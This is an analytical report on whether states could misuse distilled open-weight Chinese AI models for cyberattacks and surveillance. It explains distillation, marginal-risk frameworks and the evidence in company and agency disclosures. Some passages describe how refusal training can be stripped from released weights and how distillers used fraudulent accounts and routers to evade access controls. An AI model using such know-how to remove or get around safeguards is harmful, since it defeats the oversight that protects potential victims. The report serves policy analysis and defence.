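# Misuse of distilled open-weight AI models by states for cyberattacks and surveillance: threat models and evidence

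## Distillation, open weights and the claim under examination

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). AI companies routinely use it on their own models. Accusations that Chinese developers were distilling American models without permission surfaced in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made such an accusation in detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company warned that authoritarian governments could use the resulting models for hacking, disinformation and mass surveillance, and that the danger would grow if developers released those models for anyone to download.

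Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly in this dispute: DeepSeek, whose models share its name; Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes Kimi; Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes Qwen; and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which makes GLM. All four publish models for download. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named all four, along with MiniMax and StepFun, in a joint advisory on distillation, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

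### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Classic distillation uses those probabilities directly. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match all the probabilities a large network assigned, including those for wrong answers. The probabilities for wrong answers carry much of the information, because their ratios show which things the large network treats as similar. In the paper's example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

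Their test on handwritten digits gives an idea of how much this can transfer. The large network made 67 errors, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single bias value, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

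This method needs the teacher's probabilities, and an outsider distilling a model such as GPT-5 or Claude gets only text, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SODA*. A developer in that position sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers, and trains the student to make those answers likely. The quantity that training pushes down, called the loss, is:

loss = −Σ log p_student(answer | prompt)

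The sum runs over all the collected pairs of prompt and answer. p_student(answer | prompt) is the probability that the student, given the prompt, would produce exactly the teacher's answer. It is the product of the student's probabilities for each token in turn. If the student gives a short answer a probability of 0.01, that pair adds about 4.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the pair adds about 0.7. The formula doesn't use the teacher's own probabilities, so the developer needs only the teacher's text and can compute everything else on its own machines. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) used this loss on just 4,000 teacher answers, with no access to the teacher's parameters or training data.

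Text carries less information than the full probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the text-only method, the spread of probabilities over the next token collapses to a 1 on the token the teacher produced and a 0 on every other token. The text-only method is therefore ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on machine-written text.

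It can still work well. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the approach for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Ideally the student would learn from every possible translation, weighted by the teacher's probability for it, but there are far too many, so Kim and Rush kept one per sentence. In German-to-English tests, that one translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, yet their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. They also pointed out that answers drawn at random from the teacher can be used to estimate the loss over all possible translations, so more answers make up for some of what each one leaves out. This is probably one reason the accusers emphasize how many exchanges each developer collected.

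Chen and colleagues list two weaknesses of pure imitation. The student model sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop. In use, it also has to continue from its own text, so early mistakes lead to later ones. Newer methods try to fix these problems using only text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and used its classifications as feedback. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one automated test of chat answers. Though striking for chat, this result is weak evidence about long tasks such as breaking into a network.

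The accusers also use "distillation" for more than copying answers. Anthropic counts requests in which DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model. It also counts the use of Claude to write large numbers of practice tasks. The term still fits because grades and tasks are outputs too, but in these cases the student model learns partly by trial and error, so the formula above describes only part of the process.

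Distillation does not give a developer the teacher model itself. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale but lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own (Toner, 2026).

### Three meanings of "stripped-down copy"

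People who worry about distilled models often picture a "stripped-down copy." That phrase conflates three largely unrelated properties: being smaller than the original, imitating a rival company's model, and lacking safeguards against misuse.

Toner cites Google's Gemini Flash models, which are smaller versions of larger Gemini models, as a routine use of distillation. Google distills its own models, not a rival's, and the process does not require it to leave out the safeguards.

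Chinese models suspected of imitating American ones are often large. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Imitating another company's model can also be legitimate. Nvidia has long used DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, and DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. In its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation under a permissive licence as authorised. Most commercial services, however, forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Distillation that breaks such terms is unauthorised,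 and the accusers also call it "illicit", "malicious" or "adversarial". Toner describes it as a breach of contract.

A model that was not distilled can also lack safeguards. Its developer may never have added them, or someone may have removed them through further training. Meta's Llama models are as vulnerable to such removal as DeepSeek's.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places releases on a seven-level scale, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, code and training data are all published without restrictions. Most so-called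 open-source models fall in the middle, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data.

How somebody runs a model matters as much as whether its weights are public. In hosted use, the model runs on a company's machines, and that company can monitor what users do. In self-hosted use, it runs on the user's own machines, where the developer can neither see nor stop what the user does. An open-weight model allows both. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, for example, outsiders could use it only through Moonshot. Demand so overwhelmed the company's computers that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days later, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, ten days after the unveiling, which let other companies host K3 and anyone with enough hardware run it privately.

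"Enough hardware" is a real condition. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, put the minimum for running that model oneself at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Kimi K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. These requirements exclude hobbyists and many small criminal groups, but they are no great obstacle to a government.

### Which safeguards survive release

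In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes safeguards built into a model's weights from those applied around the model. Monitoring, automatic filters and account bans require control over access, so developers cannot enforce them everywhere once the weights are public. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains part of the published weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

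Bengio and colleagues describe a more robust option, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In research they cite, this resisted harmful retraining ten times better than defences added after training, though the model may also lose useful abilities. That loss looks hard to avoid for hacking, since finding a flaw takes the same skills whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it.

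| Safeguard | Hosted use | Self-hosted use |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The host can apply them | None |
| Monitoring of prompts and answers | The host can carry it out | None |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The host can run them | Only if the user chooses to |
| Refusal training | In place unless the host removes it | In the download, but often easy to undo |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Lasts | Lasts until someone trains the knowledge back in |
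| Later fixes, or withdrawal of the model | The host can impose them | Existing copies stay as they are |

The "host" in the middle column may be a company other than the developer. Any company that offers an open-weight model to customers decides for itself how closely to monitor them.

Release is also irreversible, so the developer's last chance to act is before it. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening. Cornelißen reports that the weights were released on 28 August. Two weeks of hardening may not withstand a determined user with the weights for long. Still, the delay is evidence against the view that Chinese developers are indifferent to safeguards.

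### The claim and its four links

Anthropic's argument of February 2026 has four links:

- Chinese developers copy capabilities from American models through distillation.
- The copies are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals.
- Foreign developers can feed the unprotected capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and authoritarian governments can then use them for offensive hacking, disinformation and mass surveillance.
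- If the developers release the copies openly, the capabilities spread beyond any single government's control.

Each link is a separate factual question, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The dispute over copied capabilities is mainly about the extent of the copying. Anthropic holds that the recent advances of Chinese developers "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner told the Senate that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that public information does not settle how much this helps them. Toner also said that distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason they keep up. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it competes with these companies, and it uses the finding in the same post to defend US export controls on chips. But only the company that runs the teacher model can see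 the traffic, so no disinterested observer has better evidence.

The loss formula shows why a distilled model might lack safeguards. The student learns from the teacher's answers, which do not include the filters and monitoring around the teacher. If the prompts are all about coding, the answers also contain few refusals to imitate. The finished model may still have safeguards, because its developer can add refusal training. The accusers differ on whether safeguards are lost through neglect or on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum writes of copying capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures, which is a claim about neglect. White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged intent in an April 2026 memo, writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Testing a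 model's refusals can show that its safeguards are weak, but not that anyone intended them to be.

Anthropic says that foreign developers "can" pass the capabilities on to hostile governments, which few people would dispute. Evidence from actual operations is needed to show whether this has happened and whether the copies gave those governments anything they lacked. The capabilities could also reach a government without an open release, since a Chinese agency could ask a Chinese company for a model that nobody else may download.

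Open release therefore matters most for everyone else, including governments with no strong AI developer of their own. People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and presents the number as an achievement, and downloads don't measure how many people use the models, but there is no serious doubt that the models have spread widely. The role of distillation in that spread is much less clear, because an open-weight model that was not distilled from an American one would spread in the same way.

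Some links are more necessary to the harm than others. Even if a distilled model had excellent refusal training, a capable government could probably remove that training once the weights were public, and the outcome would be much the same. But if distillation contributed little to the model's abilities, stopping distillation would do little to prevent the harm, even if the hacking or surveillance were real.

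A reported case of misuse bears on the whole of Anthropic's claim only if the developer distilled the model from a rival's, the user ran the weights on their own machines, and the user was a state. For example, a state hacking group's use of a hosted American model shows that governments want AI help with hacking, but it is not evidence about distilled models.

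## How the harm could come about: threat models and the test of added risk

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what obstacles they face. Anthropic's warning covers several different threat models, because a model trained on an American rival's answers could reach a government in at least four ways. The developer's own government could use it. A state's hackers could download the released weights and run them privately. A country with no frontier developer could adopt the model as its own, and contractors or volunteers could use it on a state's behalf.

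### Four pathways

In the most direct pathway, a model passes from a developer to its own government, where the user may be a national intelligence service or a police ministry. This requires no open release. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the most capable states as highly skilled in both AI and hacking. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that some of them hold enough malware to train a model that writes new malware able to evade current filters. Such a state has little need of a model to teach it hacking and would mainly use one to save labour, for instance in finding the valuable files in a mass of stolen data. A model could also save labour in surveillance and censorship, where reading is a large part of the work.

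The limits on this state depend on the task. When it watches its own population, it can compel companies to hand over data, so access to targets is hardly a problem. But running a large model over a whole country's messages would take a great many chips, which US export controls make harder for China to get. In foreign espionage, the state still has to find a way into each network, and it needs people to decide what to steal and to act on the stolen information.

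State hackers who download released weights already have operators, tools and servers. According to the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI companies report that state-linked and criminal groups use models to translate technical sources, analyse disclosed flaws, develop ways to evade detection and write code for hacking tools. Most of this saves the groups time or makes up for language skills they lack. A hosted model can do the same jobs, so the main attraction of self-hosting is secrecy. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that developers cannot trace an incident to its source, and that users can remove any watermark identifying text or images as machine-made, which matters for propaganda. Z.AI, one of the accused Chinese developers, co-wrote that framework with the safety organisation Concordia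 AI, so these concerns are not limited to Americans.

Self-hosting has its own costs. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that users who cannot afford the hardware for the largest models must use small ones, which are typically weaker than the best closed models. Even a government faces other costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace service fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and validation. If a cheap model flags more suspected software flaws but is wrong about more of them, checking them can use up the money saved on finding them.

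The need for skilled staff used to look like the strongest limit on misuse. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. That forecast now looks wrong, at least for weakly defended networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the strongest closed models were completing a simulated attack on such a network in six or seven of ten attempts.

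Woodward and Rogoyski also explain why a country with no frontier developer might want open weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that defenders can lose access to closed models and that open weights are a hedge against that loss. A government that wants to attack others could want open weights for the same reason.

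Such a government may have competent hackers but limited money. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and a released model would save the government the cost and years of building its own. The model could also make up for a shortage of people who read the target's language. But the government would still need hardware to run the model at scale, and staff to turn a break-in into usable intelligence.

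Contractors and proxies include firms that sell intrusion tools to governments, hackers for hire, and volunteers who take a side in a war. The NCSC considered it almost certain that commercial intrusion firms would build AI into their products. One skilled team could therefore adapt and host a model, then sell the result to clients who could not do this themselves. For volunteers, the model supplies expertise. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which covers civilians who join cyber operations in a conflict, argues that civilians already widely use agents that plan their own steps towards a goal, and that the technical barrier is lower than security research suggests. The sponsoring state gains deniability but loses some control over targets and quality. Volunteers are also the group least able to pay for large models, and many would find a hosted model easier to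 use.

### Counting only what the model adds

Every one of these actors could do some harm without the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk: the risk they add beyond closed models, older technology or some other stated point of comparison. Their framework has six steps:

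1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks) and free testing kits, defenders could run the same tools on their own code first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They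 judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images faked without consent, so the framework does not always lead to a finding of low risk for open models.

Their conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is too old to settle the question now. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Their reasoning has held up better, and developers use something like it. Before releasing *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open-weight model, its developers had the security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland assess how useful it would be to attackers. The firm found that its usefulness was limited and well below that of other common open-weight models, which attackers could already use, and the developers saw no reason to block the release.

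The estimate of added risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. For a state hacking unit, the next-best tool might be last year's open-weight model, the unit's own software, or a hosted American model accessed through a false account. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted model is the safe alternative, since its safeguards can fail too.

A serious objection to the test of added risk is that if each open release is cleared by comparing it with the previous one, every release raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this "a slippery slope". Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large total even if each looks acceptable.

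### A worked example

In an invented example, a state hacking unit makes 10 successful intrusions a month unaided and 20 with a distilled open-weight model. Without that model, it would have used the next-best tool and made 17.

uplift over no AI = 20 − 10 = 10 intrusions a month

marginal risk of the model = 20 − 17 = 3 intrusions a month

Someone who reports that the model doubled the unit's output is correct, but withholding the model would have prevented only 3 intrusions a month.

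Distillation needs a further step, because the developer might have reached the same ability by other means, only later. Suppose distillation brought the model forward by six months:

effect of distillation = 3 intrusions a month × 6 months = 18 intrusions

After six months the undistilled version would have arrived and the difference would disappear. In that time the unit makes 120 intrusions, 18 of them because of distillation.

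The result depends on facts that nobody outside the unit is likely to know. If the unit has only enough analysts to handle 15 intrusions a month, it reaches 15 with either tool and the model adds nothing. If the next-best tool was itself distilled from an American model, 17 is the wrong baseline for judging distillation as a practice. If the best tool with no distillation in its lineage allows only 12, distillation accounts for 8 intrusions a month, or 48 over the six months.

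If five releases in a row each add 3 intrusions a month, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though together the releases raise the unit's output by 15 intrusions a month.

### Specifying the attacker

The example also assumed a particular unit, and all three monthly figures would change if a different group used the same model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that tests of dangerous abilities often leave the imagined attacker vague. Two laboratories may then seem to measure the same added risk while using different baselines. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

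| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more with its own institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time |
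| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Six months or more |

No tier is called "state", which is useful here because a national agency and a five-person contractor may both work for a government but would be far apart in most rows.

The AI-skill row also shows how open weights can reduce the skill each attacker needs. In Zhang's scheme, running one's own copy of a model requires the second of five skill tiers, while altering its weights, for example to train away its refusals, requires the fourth. But only one person has to reach the fourth tier. Tse and colleagues note that a single modified copy, once shared, can give many people a model with weakened safeguards. A contractor with modest AI skills could then use a copy that somebody else had altered.

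Developers rarely describe potential attackers in detail. Zhang reviewed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026 and found undefined labels such as "well-resourced". Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no descriptions of attackers, even though they cannot withdraw a model after release. Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI, however, makes the source of the threat one of its four dimensions for estimating risk.

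### Whether states gain less than novices or more

One view is that states gain least, because they already employ experts. Zhang points out that the more a user already knows, the less a model has to add. The NCSC's 2024 forecast partly supports this view. The NCSC expected AI to give novices a significant boost in phishing and other deception, from a low base, and highly capable states a smaller one. But it expected AI to give states minimal help, and novices none, in moving through a network after the first break-in.

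Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on the question. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to top-priority espionage by the most capable states, and in each estimated:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. With four steps that each work half the time, one attempt in sixteen succeeds, and making one step certain to work raises that only to one in eight. A novice who cannot do one of the steps gains nothing from help with the other three but a great deal from a model that supplies the missing one. An expert unit that can already do every step has less room to improve its success rate and would gain mainly by making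 more attempts.

The AI of late 2025 produced the largest proportional increase in expected harm in the amateur phishing scenario, while expected harm fell in the espionage scenario. The fall is weak evidence that top states gain little, because most of the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts. Its explanation was that AI tools would hinder and mislead operators, although a competent unit would presumably stop using a tool that got in its way. Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to how the model handled uncertainty ranges. Human experts assessed only one of the scenarios, ransomware against small firms, and predicted much larger increases than the model's estimates. Across all nine scenarios, an attacker's skill had no consistent link to its gain.

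The study also uses a world without useful AI as its baseline, so it estimates the equivalent of the 10 in the worked example but not the 3. It measures harm in dollars, which suits ransomware better than spying.

The argument that states gain more starts with money. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Money also buys better results from the same model. Zhang cites AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text, which takes more computing time. A large organisation can also run many operations in parallel and keep going after failures. Attempts are becoming cheap, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC figure of about £65 for a full AI attempt at a simulated company network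 in early 2026.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Novices probably do gain more relative to where they started, but a unit that goes from 10 intrusions to 13 has added three times as many as a novice who goes from none to one, probably against better-chosen targets. The total harm that governments can do depends more on the number and choice of operations than on relative gains. By that measure, the unit's advantage in hardware and staff seems likely to outweigh its experts' smaller need for help.

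It is harder to judge how much the states in the middle would gain. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give capable but resource-constrained states only minimal help with malware and exploits, largely because these states lacked good training data. A downloadable model that already has those skills would remove much of that obstacle. If so, the third pathway may now offer the largest gains over what a state could do before, though this is an inference and nobody seems to have measured it.

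### Three questions for every case

Reports of misuse seldom include the numbers needed for the worked example, but they usually contain enough information to try to answer three simpler questions. These questions separate the effects of distillation, open weights and state power.

| Question | What a yes would show | What a no would show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer distill the model from a rival's? | Preventing distillation might have delayed or weakened the tool | Preventing distillation would not have stopped this case |
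| Did the user run the weights on its own machines? | No AI provider could watch the prompts or close the account | A provider could have intervened, so the case says little about releasing weights |
| Was the user a state, or working for one? | A government saw enough value in the model to use it | The model can help someone do harm, but any gain to states remains a guess |

The question about distillation is the hardest to answer. An investigator who finds a Qwen model on a hacker's server learns the model's name but nothing about its training data. Bengio and colleagues mention research into how to tell whether one model was distilled from another, but a positive result would not show whether the hacking skills came from the teacher model, because the developer may have copied mostly chat answers and taught the model to program by other means.

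Kapoor and colleagues distinguish running a model on one's own hardware from running it on rented cloud machines or through a service that specialises in hosting models. The model's developer cannot see what users do on a rented machine, but the cloud company can still cut them off. A specialised host knows which models its customers run and could help the developer monitor them.

Investigators attribute operations to governments with varying confidence, and proxies make attribution harder because a contractor may work for a ministry one month and for itself the next.

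Answering yes to all three questions would establish that a state had used a distilled model on its own machines. An investigator would still have to estimate how much the model added by comparing the result with what the same people could have done with their next-best tool, and intruders have no reason to leave a record of that.

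## What companies and governments have disclosed about distillation

### Anthropic's counts

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported Chinese attempts to distill their models. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that Anthropic's February report was the most detailed. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. MiniMax therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%.

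DeepSeek's prompts covered reasoning on many kinds of task. Some had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which gives a student model the reasoning to imitate as well as the answer. Others had Claude grade answers or produce censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions. Moonshot sought skills in reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. MiniMax focused on coding and tool use by agents.

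Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it traced metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary programmers also rush to try new models, so the switch is weak evidence by itself. The links to individual staff are stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic's post contains no logs and only one approximate example of a prompt.

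The exchange counts are harder to interpret than the attribution. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there who want it for any purpose tend to go through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Anthropic identifies the distillation traffic by looking for huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few skills. That should work well when the same data-analysis prompt arrives tens of thousands of times with small variations. It seems less reliable for coding, where an agent doing ordinary work can also send hundreds of similar requests. Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may come from its engineers using Claude to write software.

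According to Reuters, Anthropic told the Senate in a June 2026 letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the accusation is accurate, the operators' 45-day total was well above the combined total for the other three companies.

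OpenAI's evidence gives some independent support because it comes from a different company's records. In a February 2026 letter to the House of Representatives, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distill its models, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Just Security quotes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. Both companies could be wrong or exaggerating, but outright invention looks very unlikely because they are rivals with separate logs.

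### The September advisory

The broadest government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026. The agencies accuse six developers of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. For five of the developers, the agencies list the models the developers drew on and the skills they wanted.

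| Company and period | Its own models | American models it drew on | Skills it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, late 2024 to mid-2025 | V3, R1 | Twelve, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Legal tasks, writing, answering questions, coaching, agent functions |
| Moonshot, from mid-2025 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3, and many others | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
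| Alibaba, late 2025 | Qwen family | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax, late 2025 | M2 | Claude and Gemini models | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun, late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 models | Coding, agent functions |

The agencies add that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

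DeepSeek's list does not fit the dates beside it. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve teacher models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" match no OpenAI product exactly, and the other eight came later:

- Claude 3.7: February 2025
- The Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews: spring 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4: May 2025
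- Grok 4: July 2025
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1: August 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: late September 2025, outside even the agencies' own period

The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek kept the old names for new versions. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 before the end of the year, so the later American models could have contributed to these versions. The agencies may also have listed every model that DeepSeek's accounts queried, even if the answers weren't used for training. A drafting error is also possible.

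The list is poor evidence about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, because it doesn't include o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024. R1's main advance was in reasoning. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has built open models, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of extracting hidden reasoning from its models, and o1 would have been the obvious model to extract it from.

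Some other entries are not clearly unauthorised distillation. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for download under a permissive licence. The agencies also say that MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. That may break Anthropic's rules on access from China, but using a model to write software is different from training a rival on its answers.

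The agencies write that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not mean that the government ordered the campaigns or received the resulting models, and the passage that repeats this judgement gives no evidence for it. The government could easily have known about something that Anthropic had described publicly seven months earlier.

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company collected is weak evidence of how much worse its models would have been without that data.

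### How much the copied data could add

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a good place to test this. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when estimating the data that Moonshot and MiniMax took. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected:

150,000 × 10,000 = 1.5 billion tokens

150,000 × 25,000 = 3.75 billion tokens

Lambert's team fine-tuned its own open model, Olmo 3, on 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 samples would amount to at most about a fifth of that. Developers usually train large models on trillions of tokens to give them general knowledge. Lambert expected the samples to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He guessed that a small team had been experimenting, perhaps without most of the company knowing.

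The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek may matter slightly more than their number suggests. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own model, so the true number is probably higher. Claude's grades can also be more useful than its answers, because a developer can train its own grading model on a few thousand of them and then run that model as often as it likes. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek did this, and 150,000 exchanges cannot account for a frontier model's capabilities.

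By contrast, Lambert estimated that the other campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of it MiniMax's, and thought this could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Distillation helps most where a developer has no training process of its own for a skill. But the data are hard to use well, and researchers have often found that training on a teacher's answers unexpectedly makes the student worse. The best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Most of the computation goes into generating those attempts, which the student has to do itself.

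Lambert concluded that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese developers' later-stage training. He also described it as a shortcut to more computing power, since buying answers from an American service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that distillation undermines export controls, though Lambert disagrees with the company about how much distillation matters.

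*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives the largest total, at least 44.8 million exchanges. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published it as the online companion to an October 2026 report. The total is not a new measurement but the sum of Anthropic's two disclosures, 16 million and 28.8 million. SCSP labels the numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

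More usefully, SCSP charts American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the two countries' best models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, and the gap widened during much of the period they cover. Earlier distillation could have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown even more without the later campaigns. SCSP concedes that benchmarks cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. Still, if distillation were the core of the strategy, one might expect the gap to have narrowed during the campaigns.

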